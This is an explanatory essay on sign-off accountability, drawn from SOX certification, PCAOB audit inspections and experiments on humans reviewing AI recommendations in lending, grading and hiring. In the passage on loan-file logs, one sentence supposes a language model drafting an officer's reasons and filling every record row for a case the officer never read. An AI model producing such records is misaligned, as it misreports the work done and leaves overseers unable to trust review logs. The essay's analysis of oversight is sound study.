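*What's in a Name?* (2019), by Lauren Cunningham, Li (who also worked on the British study) and colleagues, dealt with this by adding two comparison groups: companies that already disclosed their audit partner at shareholder meetings, and companies whose auditors had signed just before the rule took effect. Several measures of quality rose at the companies newly covered by the rule, but on eight of nine measures the change was not significantly different from that in the comparison groups. On the ninth, the newly covered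 companies recognised bad news in their profits faster relative to good news. Fees rose about 4% relative to the early disclosers but not significantly relative to the other group. The results rule out large effects on the eight measures, but not modest ones of up to a third of a standard deviation.

The personal signature is the obvious candidate to explain Britain's improvement. American partners still sign only the firm's name, and their own names appear on a form that may not be filed until 35 days after the audit report. The PCAOB had first considered a personal signature, partly because it expected signing to have a psychological effect, but accounting firms objected that partners would face more lawsuits. Steven Harris, a board member who had wanted partners to sign, called the form a compromise.

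There are other explanations, however. American partners already faced more lawsuits and tougher inspections than partners elsewhere, so publishing their names may have worried them little more. The British rule also came just after a financial crisis, when auditors had other good reasons to be cautious. Comparing them with auditors abroad accounts for this only if the crisis affected both groups in the same way. The British result is probably the best evidence that signing improves checking, but it comes from highly trained professionals who sign far less often than a loan officer does.

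### Collecting signatures from below

A chief executive cannot personally check the accounts of a company with 50 subsidiaries. Many chief executives therefore use sub-certification, in which the head and the finance manager of each unit sign a letter before the chief executive signs. The letter typically states that the unit's figures are right and that the signer has reported any fraud or control failure they know of. Those managers may ask their own staff for similar letters. SOX does not require these letters, but they help the top officers certify that important information reaches them.

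At its best, sub-certification requires the people who might know about a problem to state in writing that there isn't one. A plant accountant who has seen invoices backdated has to report it, refuse to sign, or lie. The chief executive also learns which unit has not signed and can ask why.

Each signer can rely on the signature below instead of checking. Skilling did this informally at Enron, signing once two colleagues had signed. If the plant accountant signs without looking and everyone above relies on that signature, nobody has checked. The letters may even make it safer for the top executive to sign, since an executive with 50 clean letters can plausibly claim to have known nothing. In 2005 a jury acquitted Richard Scrushy, the former chief executive of HealthSouth and the first to stand trial for false certification under SOX, after his lawyers argued that subordinates had deceived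 him. The executive remains legally responsible for the certification, but in practice it becomes harder to show that any one person should have caught the error.

A bank could easily build the same structure for its loan model. Officers would click "reviewed" on each case, team leaders would certify each month that their officers had reviewed every case, and a director would certify the whole process to a regulator. The director's statement would be only as reliable as the thousands of clicks beneath it.

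### Telling others whom to ask

Naming the signer can be useful after something goes wrong, even if it did not make the signer more careful. When a company restates its accounts, investors can now look up who led the audit and which other companies that partner audits. Aobdia, Castellani and Richardson report in *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) that the partner's other clients had returns 0.86 percentage points lower around the announcement than other companies affected by the restatement. The drop was larger when the restatement was more severe.

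Earlier researchers had found no significant market reaction when the forms naming partners first appeared. The two results are consistent, because a name is not very informative until someone can connect it to a failure. Aobdia and colleagues argue that studies of a disclosure rule's first year may therefore miss much of its value.

A bank could use names in the same way. If it found that an officer had approved a plainly mistaken refusal, it could check that officer's other cases for more. But it has to find the first mistake, and wrong refusals rarely come to light on their own. Names in the log would help more if the bank also retested a sample of cases, or if applicants could appeal, much as treating doctors can challenge a named reviewer under California's SB 1120.

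### Being answerable when a machine gives the advice

*Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) tested accountability on students using an automated aid in a simulated flight task. The aid monitored the instruments and told the students when to act, but it sometimes missed a problem or gave a wrong instruction. The students could check the instruments themselves. Those who expected to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, missed fewer problems and followed fewer wrong instructions than those who were not accountable. Accountability for something else, such as speed, did not bring the same benefit. A bank that makes officers sign for each decision but judges them on cases per hour may therefore be holding them accountable for the wrong thing.

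The result was weaker with professionals. In an earlier simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), telling airline pilots that they would be accountable made no significant difference, perhaps because professional pilots already feel about as accountable as an experimenter can make them feel. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

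Lerner and Tetlock's research review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), helps explain why accountability sometimes fails. It distinguishes accountability for how people decide from accountability for how their decisions turn out. People who expect to explain their reasoning tend to consider the evidence more evenly, while people judged only on results are more likely to become defensive and stick to a course already chosen. The students in the flight task did improve when they were accountable for accuracy, but they had reliable instruments, so wanting to be right gave them a clear reason to check. A loan officer, by contrast, can study a file properly and still approve a loan that defaults.

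Lerner and Tetlock also found that accountability works best when people learn of it before they form an opinion and don't know what their audience wants to hear. An officer who clicks to sign off at the end of a case has already seen the recommendation and probably formed a view. If managers ask questions only about overrides, the officer also knows that accepting the recommendation causes less trouble.

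Even the right kind of accountability can make some judgments worse. Lerner and Tetlock describe experiments in which accountable people gave more weight to irrelevant details, apparently because they were trying to use all the information they were given. A loan officer who expects to justify each decision might catch more of the model's errors but also reverse more of its correct refusals for bad reasons.

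## How a signed review is meant to work, and how auditors test it

A bank that wants to hold loan officers accountable for how they review cases, as well as how many they close, needs a way to find out afterwards what they did. Auditors have had the same problem with managers' signatures since Section 404 took effect. They break the review into steps and look for evidence of each one.

### One month of expenses

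Suppose a company's controller, who runs its accounting department, compares each month's expenses with the budget. Company policy is to investigate any line more than 5% above or below budget. In early April the controller receives the figures for March.

| Expense | Budget | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries | $6,000,000 | $6,060,000 | +1.0% |
| Advertising | $1,600,000 | $1,552,000 | −3.0% |
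| Rent | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | 0.0% |
| Freight | $1,000,000 | $1,002,000 | +0.2% |
| Travel | $400,000 | $436,000 | +9.0% |
| Total | $10,000,000 | $10,050,000 | +0.5% |

The review depends on an accountant having already confirmed that the report covers every department and that its totals match the company's ledger. The controller also needs a rough idea of what the figures should be, which here comes from the budget. Only travel crosses the 5% threshold, so the controller asks the head of sales why it is $36,000 over budget. The head of sales says the annual conference was in March this year instead of April.

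The controller asks for the invoices, where a careless reviewer might just write "conference" on the sheet and sign it. The conference accounts for only $21,000, and the other $15,000 is an airline bill that a clerk entered twice. The clerk removes the duplicate, and the controller checks the corrected figure and looks for other double entries from the same airline. The controller then writes down the question, the evidence and the correction, and signs.

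With a 10% threshold, nobody would have asked about travel and the duplicate would have stayed in the accounts. Even a 5% threshold allows a difference of $300,000 a month on salaries, so if real salaries were on budget, a payroll clerk could add $200,000 of pay for invented employees without prompting a question. An error can also be bigger than the threshold, which limits only the gap between the reported figure and the budget. If unfilled jobs had kept real salaries 2% under budget, the clerk could add $400,000 and the controller would see a line only 4.7% over.

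An incomplete report is worse. Suppose $120,000 of freight bills from the last week of March were still in someone's inbox when the system produced the report. Freight cost 12% more than budget, but the controller sees a difference of 0.2%, which even a 1% threshold would not flag. The budget can hide errors too. If the company based it on last year's spending, which also included duplicate bills, this year's duplicates will look normal. And executives who record running costs as assets, as WorldCom's did, can make an expense line match its budget exactly.

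In every one of these cases the controller could follow the policy and sign honestly.

### Design and operation

Under the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the current US standard for auditing internal control, auditors test a control's design separately from its operation. The design is effective if the control could prevent or catch material errors or fraud when competent people with enough authority carry it out as prescribed. The control operates effectively if such people do carry it out that way.

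A policy that told the controller to compare only the $10 million total with the budget would be a failure of design, because the total could be off by $500,000 before anyone asked a question, even if the controller was diligent. If the policy were sound but the controller signed the March sheet without reading it, that would be a failure of operation.

At the bank, the review fails in design if the loan officer's screen gives no access to the applicant's bank statements, and in operation if the statements are one click away but officers don't open them.

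The PCAOB ranks four kinds of test by how much evidence they ordinarily give. Asking people what they do gives the least, and auditors may not rely on that alone to conclude that a control works. Watching people do it is better, and inspecting documents is better still. Re-performance, in which the auditor carries out the control again, gives the best evidence. For the March review, an auditor could produce a new report from the ledger, work out which lines crossed 5%, and see whether the controller had followed up on each.

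Re-performance works better for arithmetic than for judgement. An auditor can easily recompute the 9% on travel, but two competent people might disagree about how much proof to require from the head of sales. For an estimate, such as how many customers will fail to pay, there may be no invoice to check it against.

Under the standard, a control can count as effective even if people sometimes depart from it. But PCAOB rules call for more evidence where a control is more likely to fail or its failure would matter more. Auditors should also vary their tests from year to year so that the company cannot predict them.

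### What a signature proves

In October 2013, PCAOB staff issued Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11, which warned auditors about recurring failures in their work on internal controls. The law firm Davis Polk's *Audit Committees Encouraged to Review PCAOB Concerns on Internal Control Audits* gives the inspection findings behind the alert. Each year since 2010, auditors in about 15% of inspected audits had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinion on a company's controls. Inspectors found other deficiencies in a further 16%. Auditors had recurring problems testing management review controls, among other areas.

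The Center for Audit Quality (CAQ), a policy organisation affiliated with the American Institute of CPAs, summarised the alert for audit firms in *Select Auditing Considerations for the 2013 Audit Cycle*. According to the summary, checking that someone signed off a review provides "little or no evidence by itself" about whether the control is effective. The auditor has to find out whether the review was precise enough to catch a material error, and what the reviewer did about anything that looked wrong.

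Precision depends partly on the purpose of the review. A manager who reads the expense report to decide where to cut spending may not be looking for accounting errors. Precision also depends on how much the report combines figures, on the criteria for investigating a difference, and on whether the reviewer works the same way each time. A review is more precise when the reviewer can predict the figure well, which is easier for rent than for legal fees. The review must also address the particular error that could occur. For example, comparing the recorded value of a warehouse's stock with the budget provides little evidence of whether the stock exists.

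The auditor also considers how often the review happens, whether the reviewer has the competence and authority to do it, and what information the reviewer uses. If that information comes from a computer system, the auditor must test both the review and the controls that keep the information accurate and complete. By testing those controls, an auditor might discover that freight bills were missing from the March report.

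To judge whether the review operates as designed, the auditor typically examines evidence of how the reviewer found and investigated significant differences, and what they concluded. For March, that means the invoices, the correction and the controller's notes. The controller's assurance that "I always look into these" is not enough.

CAQ also reminded auditors that finding no errors in the accounts does not prove that a control works. The clerks may have made none that year. The same mistake is easy to make with a loan model. If the model is right about 900 of 1,000 refusals, an officer who signs off on all 1,000 refusals without reading them will also be right 90% of the time.

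### What inspectors still find

The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026) describes a case that closely resembles the controller's. An unnamed industrial company had someone compare its spending on long-lived assets with the budget. KPMG chose this review as a control to test, but did not evaluate what the reviewer did to investigate the differences. KPMG also asked whether a control over system changes covered the reports used in the review, but did not check the answer.

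In another case, a team at a lender was supposed to re-check the risk ratings of a sample of commercial loans each year, following a plan the audit committee had approved. The team had not finished its reviews, and KPMG did not take this into account when it tested the control.

Inspectors put eight of the 64 KPMG audits they reviewed in the most serious category, in which the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion on the accounts, the controls or both. This doesn't necessarily mean the accounts were wrong or the controls had failed. Inspectors often cannot tell whether either happened, because they work from the auditor's files and the company's public disclosures.

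Audit firms have their own sign-off that should catch such gaps. An engagement quality reviewer evaluates the audit team's significant judgements before the firm issues its report. According to CAQ, the PCAOB reported in December 2013 that this reviewer should have identified the problem in a number of deficient audits. So a manager, an auditor and the auditor's reviewer can all sign without anyone having established what the manager's review involved.

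The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) estimates that 39% of audits inspected in 2024 fell into the most serious category, down from 46% in 2023. At the Big Four firms (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PwC) the rate was 20%. These rates aren't comparable with the 15% from 2013, which covered only opinions on controls. The 2023 and 2024 rates probably overstate how common bad audits are, since inspectors mostly choose audits that look risky. In 2024 the rate was about 19% among audits picked at random and about 37% among those picked for risk.

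In the 2025 inspections, the Big Four's combined rate fell to 8%. Deloitte's fell from 14% to 5%, according to Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*. An Ernst & Young executive credited the firm's results to investment in technology, data analytics and people, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. Grant Thornton, a smaller firm, also improved but still had serious deficiencies in nine of 27 audits.

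The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) suggests a less flattering explanation, that the regulator may have become more lenient. It puts the odds that chance produced the Big Four's improvement at about 1 in 14,000. The SEC had recently replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut the board's budget. The PCAOB also published no study of how the firms had improved so much, though it had published one a year earlier after a smaller improvement. The author admits that this is speculation, and outsiders cannot easily check it because the law keeps exchanges between inspectors and firms confidential.

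Better audits and gentler inspectors would both produce fewer findings. A bank has the same trouble interpreting a low override rate, which could come from a good model or from officers who never disagree with it.

### What companies say about the paperwork

If a signature proves little, auditors can ask for a fuller record of the review. *Perspectives on Management Review Controls* (Fogarty, Beasley and Prawitt, 2020), a study that CAQ co-sponsored, examined what happened when they did. It drew on 24 interviews with accounting staff at eight public companies and eight interviews with those companies' auditors, all held between April 2018 and October 2019. The interviews concentrated on reviews that require a lot of judgement.

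Most interviewees thought SOX had improved financial reporting, but the companies consistently complained about documentation. They felt auditors wanted a record of every piece of data, discussion and line of thought behind a review. Each addition led to more questions, and the answers required more documents. The companies also said expectations kept changing while the written rules stayed the same, and they blamed PCAOB inspections. Auditors had concluded that inspectors would assume any undocumented step had been skipped. Some audit files even recorded which school a reviewer had attended.

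This is a small study of companies that volunteered. Its other sponsor was the research arm of an association of financial executives. Auditors and finance executives both have reasons to want less paperwork, and the researchers interviewed no regulators. So the study is better evidence of what companies resent than of how much documentation is excessive.

Still, Fogarty and colleagues make one argument that doesn't depend on the interviews: a longer record can reveal as little about the quality of a review as a set of initials. A controller could write three paragraphs about the sales conference without opening an invoice. More detail helps when an outsider can check it against something else, such as the airline's bill.

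For reviews that depend heavily on judgement, Fogarty and colleagues recommend that auditors observe more and rely less on documents. Some companies already let auditors sit in on the meetings where managers discuss an estimate. The PCAOB usually ranks documents above observation, but observation makes sense where the documents would be little more than slides and an attendance list. Fogarty and colleagues recognise that managers may undermine this test by meeting beforehand to agree on what to say.

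A loan officer's review includes checking whether a debt still exists, which another person can repeat from the documents. It also includes deciding whether an applicant with an irregular income is a reasonable risk, and that decision is harder to reconstruct from a file.

### A loan file that an outsider could test

Suppose the model recommends refusing a $20,000 loan because the applicant's debt repayments, including the new loan, would be $1,080 a month. That is 45% of her $2,400 monthly income, above the bank's limit of 40%. But the total includes $310 for a car loan she paid off in April. Without it, repayments would be $770, or 32% of her income. The loan officer notices the mistake in August and approves the loan.

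The bank's log shows the officer's name, the time and the word "overridden". An outsider could conclude that the officer had reviewed the case only if the file contained evidence of the steps an auditor looks for in the controller's review.

| Step | What the file needs | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Data | What the officer saw, the model version, and who checked that the data were complete and current | The screen as it appeared, with a credit report from March |
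| Expectation | The standard the officer applied | Repayments of no more than 40% of income |
| Threshold | The kind of mismatch that requires a question | Any listed debt with no payment in the last two months |
| Inquiry | What the officer compared or asked | Statements for June and July show no car payment, so the officer asks for proof that the loan has ended |
| Resolution | The answer and its effect on the decision | The car lender confirms the April payoff, repayments fall to 32% of income, and the officer approves the loan |
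| Reviewer | Name, time, competence, authority, and whether the officer could still stop the refusal | A trained officer with power to approve loans of this size, before the bank has sent the refusal |

An outsider with this file could repeat the comparison and reach the same answer. They could also spot a design flaw, since a credit report from March was too old for a decision in August.

Refusals the officer leaves unchanged are harder to test, and they will usually be much more common. The controller's sheet includes the lines the controller didn't need to question, so an auditor can confirm that they were within 5%. The loan file would likewise have to record the checks that found no problem, including which debts the officer compared with which statements.

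Phiri (2026) argues in *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a European Commission forum, that AI logs often lack much of this. In Phiri's example, a clinician overrides an AI recommendation. Six months later, many organisations can show that the override happened, but far fewer can show what the clinician saw, how confident the model was, which version produced the recommendation, what other information was available, and whether the clinician could still have intervened. This is one practitioner's opinion, offered without data, and Phiri has since developed a framework for recording such things. But it is plausible, since the EU AI Act does not require most systems' logs to show even who reviewed an output.

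A log of clicks would also omit the standard the officer applied, the mismatch that prompted a question, the answer to that question, and the reasons for the refusals the officer accepted.

Some of these gaps are permanent. Royce Priem, replying to Phiri, pointed out that nobody can later reconstruct what a reviewer saw, or whether the decision could still be reversed, unless the system recorded it at the time. A bank that replaces its model in June and receives a complaint in September may not be able to reproduce the screen the officer relied on.

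Software could record the data, the model version and the documents an officer opened while taking little of the officer's time, but the inquiry and its resolution have to come from the officer. At five minutes each, written notes on 1,000 refusals would take 83 hours, so officers would be tempted to paste in standard phrases. Another participant in the forum discussion suggested using AI agents to capture the context of decisions automatically. A third, Mototsugu Shiraki, replied that such monitoring can verify that a step took place but cannot supply the person's reasoning if nobody recorded it. If the bank also let a language model draft the officer's reasons, the model could fill every row of the table for a case the officer had never read.

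## Whether human reviewers catch a model's errors in experiments

Researchers test reviewers on cases with known answers because a bank rarely learns which of its loan refusals were mistakes. Reviewers usually correct some of the model's wrong recommendations, but they also reverse some correct ones. When the model is more accurate than its reviewers, the model and reviewers together tend to do worse than the model alone.

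### How good a reviewer has to be

Call the share of wrong recommendations p, the detection rate d and the false override rate f. Two kinds of error remain after a review. The reviewer misses some wrong recommendations, which contributes p(1 − d) to the error rate, and spoils some right ones, which contributes (1 − p)f. The model alone would have had an error rate of p, so review reduces errors only if

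pd > (1 − p)f

The reviewer has to correct more errors than they introduce. Suppose a model makes 10,000 recommendations and gets 3% of them wrong.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate (d) | 40% | 90% |
| False override rate (f) | 2% | 0.1% |
| Wrong recommendations corrected, of 300 | 120 | 270 |
| Wrong recommendations missed | 180 | 30 |
| Right recommendations spoiled, of 9,700 | 194 | about 10 |
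| Errors after review | 374 | about 40 |
| Agreement with the model | 96.9% | 97.2% |

Someone who pressed "reviewed" 10,000 times without reading anything would have left 300 errors, a better result for the bank than Reviewer A's honest effort. Reviewer B removes almost nine errors in ten. Yet both reviewers agree with the model about 97% of the time, so a manager who looked only at the agreement rate could not tell them apart.

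The condition gets harder to meet as the model improves, because d must be more than (1 − p)/p times f.

| Share of recommendations that are wrong | How many times larger than f must d be? | Highest f at which a reviewer with d = 40% breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.3 | 17% |
| 10% | 9 | 4.4% |
| 3% | 32 | 1.2% |
| 1% | 99 | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 0.04% |

If the model is wrong once in a thousand cases, a reviewer who catches 40% of its errors corrects about four per 10,000 cases. Review then reduces total errors only if the reviewer wrongly overturns fewer than about four correct recommendations in those 10,000 cases.

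A reviewer who disagrees with the model more often therefore helps only by disagreeing in the right cases. If an officer who wants to look diligent reverses 5% of recommendations at random, d and f are both 5%, and the 300 errors become 770. Automation bias, or trusting the machine too much, lowers d because the reviewer lets more of the model's errors through, and lowers f because the reviewer leaves more of its right answers alone. Algorithm aversion, the habit of discounting advice because a machine gave it, tends to raise both.

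The formula, like the earlier example of the 1,000 refusals, counts every error equally. Reviewer A corrects 120 errors and adds 194, but still does more good than harm if the corrected errors are, on average, more than about 1.6 times as serious as the added ones.

### Grading errors that teachers could see

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) made the grading errors about as easy to find as they could. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers an exercise with five answers, a list marking each answer right or wrong, and a grade of 5 out of 10 that someone else had supposedly given. Some teachers saw four right answers, for which the fair grade was 8, and the others saw only one, for which it was 2. About half the teachers in each group read that a colleague had given the 5, and the rest that an AI system had.

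The teachers then gave their own grades. When the 5 was too harsh, their grades were on average 1.39 points from the fair grade if they thought a colleague had given the 5, and 1.59 points if they thought an AI had. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated that the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 points, or 22%. When the 5 was too generous, the label made no significant difference.

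The 22% is the headline result, but teachers graded badly under both labels. The suggested grade was off by 3 points, and even teachers who thought they were correcting a colleague were still off by 1.4 to 1.9 points on average, although the right and wrong answers were already marked. No group graded the exercise without a suggestion, so it is hard to say how much of the error came from the suggested 5 and how much from teachers' own ideas about what four right answers deserve.

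The harsh case is the relevant one for a bank, because a wrong refusal is a harsh error. Megalokonomou's explanation in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* is that when an AI is strict, "people read that as competence". The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself. Teachers rated the grader's ability only after choosing their own grade, so some may have been justifying that choice. It is also hard to reconcile the paper's statements about whether teachers thought the AI or the colleague was more able in the harsh case.

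The effect appeared among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology. It was close to zero among those who were older, had only a first degree or felt less confident. Some of the estimates overlap enough that Goulas and colleagues advise caution. Still, the results give a bank no reason to assume that its most technically minded officers will be its best reviewers.

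Every suggested grade in the experiment was wrong, so the results are evidence about d but not f. Teachers who ignored every suggestion would have looked like excellent reviewers, even if they would have ignored correct grades just as readily.

### Choosing whom to hire or lend to

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with people whose work was much closer to the loan officer's. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to.

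The applicants were real people who had already done a task. The task simulating work was to add up numbers for five minutes. The task simulating a loan was to receive money that tripled in value and decide how much to give back to the lender. The researchers therefore knew how each applicant had performed, and they paid the professionals according to the performance of one of the applicants the professionals had chosen.

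About a third of the professionals decided without AI. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that did not use gender or nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both, favouring men strongly and Germans somewhat. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the two AIs equally often. Those who decided alone tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI. The warning evidently did not lead the professionals to filter out the bias.

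But the participants often rejected the AI's advice. Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Most of them would have earned significantly more by following either AI every time. Instead, people with an AI earned no more than people without one. In the formula's terms, their false override rate was far too high for the errors they caught. The researchers had not tested the AIs on a separate set of applicants, so they may have overstated the gain from following the AIs' advice. However, they describe such low adherence as typical of other studies.

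Whether a recommendation in the experiment counts as wrong depends on whether it is judged by profit or by fairness. In the researchers' own checks, the generic AIs predicted performance with about 91–92% accuracy, compared with 85% for the fair ones. A recommendation to prefer a man could therefore be good for the lender's profits and still be discriminatory. A bank that measures d by loan defaults would not count it as an error. In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI.

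Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) tested for a related problem, selective adherence, in which people follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. In their Dutch experiments, people did not follow an algorithm more than a human expert who gave the same advice. Members of the public did follow advice more when it matched a stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The researchers did not find this among civil servants, but that test came soon after a national scandal over an algorithm used to check childcare benefits, which gave officials reason to be careful. Where selective adherence occurs, it lowers d for errors that fit the reviewer's prejudices and raises f for correct answers that don't.

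### Explanations that persuade

Having the model give its reasons might help a reviewer spot the bad ones. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment that tested this with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social ventures. In the experiment, 72 experts and 156 community volunteers screened 48 real entries to a 2024 health competition. They made some decisions alone. For others, they saw a recommendation from GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, to pass or reject the entry, with or without a written rationale.

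Screeners who saw a recommendation were 9 percentage points more likely to reject an entry. Adding a rationale made no significant difference when GPT-4 applied a factual criterion, but on matters of judgement, screeners followed recommendations with a rationale 12 percentage points more often than those without one. This was equally true of experts and volunteers.

The findings on quality have shifted between versions of the paper. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), which covers 3,002 decisions, both groups with AI did better than people working alone, and explanations brought more compliance but no further improvement. The newest version is less favourable. According to Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, it finds that only the unexplained recommendations improved decisions. The explained ones led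 screeners to reject substantially more entries that an independent expert panel thought should advance. (The panel could be wrong too, since nobody yet knows which ventures will succeed.)

These results suggest that explanations lowered d, at least for wrong rejections. They should also lower f, because people who follow the model more often override fewer of its right answers. If the two effects roughly cancel, an explanation can change what reviewers do without improving their decisions on average. ScienceToStartup, a site that summarises research, describes a similar outcome in a large experiment that varied how persuasive a language model's explanations were. It reports that the explanations increased reliance on the model but made no meaningful difference to accuracy compared with a bare prediction.

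A language model can justify a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, so a reviewer can learn little from how well the rationale is written. "This applicant's profile indicates elevated repayment risk" sounds reasonable whether or not it is true. A loan officer can look up a specific claim, such as "Her repayments include $310 a month for a car loan", but the detail helps only if the officer checks it. In the MIT Solve experiment, screeners who clicked around more when the AI recommended rejection on factual grounds were more likely to override it. Looking harder may have made them doubt the AI, or people who already doubted it may have looked harder.

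Some reviewers prefer not to see the reasons for an AI's recommendation. Rand (2026), in *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough*, reports an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School in which participants acted as lending officers and considered real requests for $10,000 loans. They often chose not to find out why an AI had rated one borrower as riskier than another, although the explanation could have revealed that race or gender played a part. They were most likely to skip the explanation when their bonus depended on the loan being repaid, and they therefore had nothing to gain from discovering that a profitable recommendation was unfair.

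Explanations may help more when people learn how their decisions turned out. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed 74 papers. People and AI together tended to beat the better of the two working alone when participants got both explanations and feedback on outcomes, and to fall short of it when they got explanations without feedback. The studies differed in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. It is still discouraging for the loan officer, because a bank can seldom find out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

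### Anchoring on the model's answer

People who see a number before making a judgement tend to stay close to it, even when they have reason not to. Psychologists call this anchoring. It lowers d because the reviewer adjusts the model's number too little, or not at all, when the model is wrong. It should lower f as well.

Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova tested how people adjust advice, and summarise the results in *Putting a Human in the Loop* on Oxford Law Blogs. In 2021 they asked 292 students at ETH, a technical university in Zurich, to use short personal profiles to predict how other people had done on a maths test. The students could take advice from a statistical model or from another person. The two sources gave almost identical estimates, and the students knew that they were equally accurate on average.

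When the students had to accept the advice as it stood, they chose the model 66% of the time. Letting them adjust the advice raised this by 7 percentage points, but their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. A reviewer should catch large errors first, but these students were less likely to adjust advice that was badly wrong than advice that was slightly wrong, and when they did adjust the bad advice, they tended to change it less.

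Anchoring may not fully explain the result. People can recognize a large error only if they have their own idea of the right answer, and a short profile gave the students little to base one on. A loan officer with the applicant's bank statements is better placed to spot errors, but one who sees only the model's summary is in much the same position as the students.

Other experiments suggest that advice can do harm even where people have some expertise. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes one in which people anchored on a risk score without becoming more accurate, and in some conditions the score widened the racial disparity in their decisions. It also mentions a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. The second result means that a reviewer's d can be lower than their unaided skill would suggest, so a bank cannot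 estimate how many of the model's errors its officers will catch by testing how well they assess loans on their own.

Reviewers can also mistake a model's agreement for independent evidence. Suppose the loan officer reads an out-of-date credit report, thinks the applicant owes too much, and becomes surer when the model recommends a refusal. If the model used the same report, its recommendation gives the officer no new evidence. *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (Zewe, 2026) describes a mathematical model by MIT researchers in which this mistake can leave a person with AI help worse off than one without it, especially when the person's original belief was wrong.

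Professional radiologists seem to make the same mistake. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, but patient information that the AI lacked did. The radiologists treated the AI's prediction as if it were independent of what they already knew. They also gave it too little weight, much as the European bankers and recruiters did. Treating the prediction as independent should lower d when the radiologist and the AI are wrong for the same reason, and giving it too little weight should raise f.

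### Rare errors and tired reviewers

A reviewer who has just checked 200 correct recommendations has good reason to expect the next one to be correct, and this is probably the most understandable form of automation bias. The bias affects people whose training should protect them. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* cites flight simulator studies in which pilots had an error rate of about 55% in situations where they could have caught the automation's mistake by checking information in front of them.

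Rare errors also weaken the incentive to check. *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that motivating people to oversee an AI becomes harder and more expensive as the AI becomes more reliable. Suppose a bank pays its officers a bonus for each error they catch. If the model is wrong in one file out of ten, a careful officer earns the bonus about once every ten files. If it is wrong in one out of a thousand, the bonus would have to be 100 times as large to pay the officer the same amount per file.

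An officer who gives up checking under these conditions has a d and an f close to zero, so the bank is left with roughly the model's own error rate and a misleading log. An officer who keeps trying may do more damage. Suppose Reviewer A, with the same d of 40% and f of 2%, moved to a model that was wrong in only 0.3% of cases. In 10,000 recommendations, A would correct 12 of the 30 errors but wrongly override 199 correct recommendations. Total errors would rise from 30 to 217, and only about one in 18 of A's overrides would be justified.

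Fatigue presumably makes all this worse, but these experiments provide little evidence of its effect. The World Economic Forum article suggests that a radiologist will drift from evaluating the image to confirming the machine's output "after the hundredth scan", which is plausible, but it gives no data. Reviewers in the experiments handled far fewer cases. Each Greek teacher graded one exercise with a suggested score, the European professionals judged 12 pairs of applicants, and the MIT Solve screeners made about 13 decisions each. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) more broadly criticizes most experimental work on oversight for using artificial checking tasks and indirect measures.

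Detection rates from such short sessions therefore probably overstate how many errors an officer catches near the end of a shift. The effect of fatigue on f is less clear, because a tired officer who accepts everything introduces no errors, while one who keeps reviewing but misreads the files will miss more errors and introduce more.

### When the model is better than its reviewer

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each compared the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as the loan officer does.

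On average, people with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. The first comparison shows whether a loan officer benefits from having the model, and a vendor will naturally quote it. The case for a law that requires a person to check a model depends on how the two together compare with the model alone.

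When people were better than the AI at the task, people and AI together outperformed both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations below that of the AI alone. On average, the combination showed losses in decision tasks, where people choose among fixed options, and a small gain that was not statistically significant in tasks where people create something, such as a text or an image.

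A study by Cabrera and colleagues, which Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, shows the contrast clearly because it kept the screen layout, participant pool and AI accuracy the same across different tasks.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

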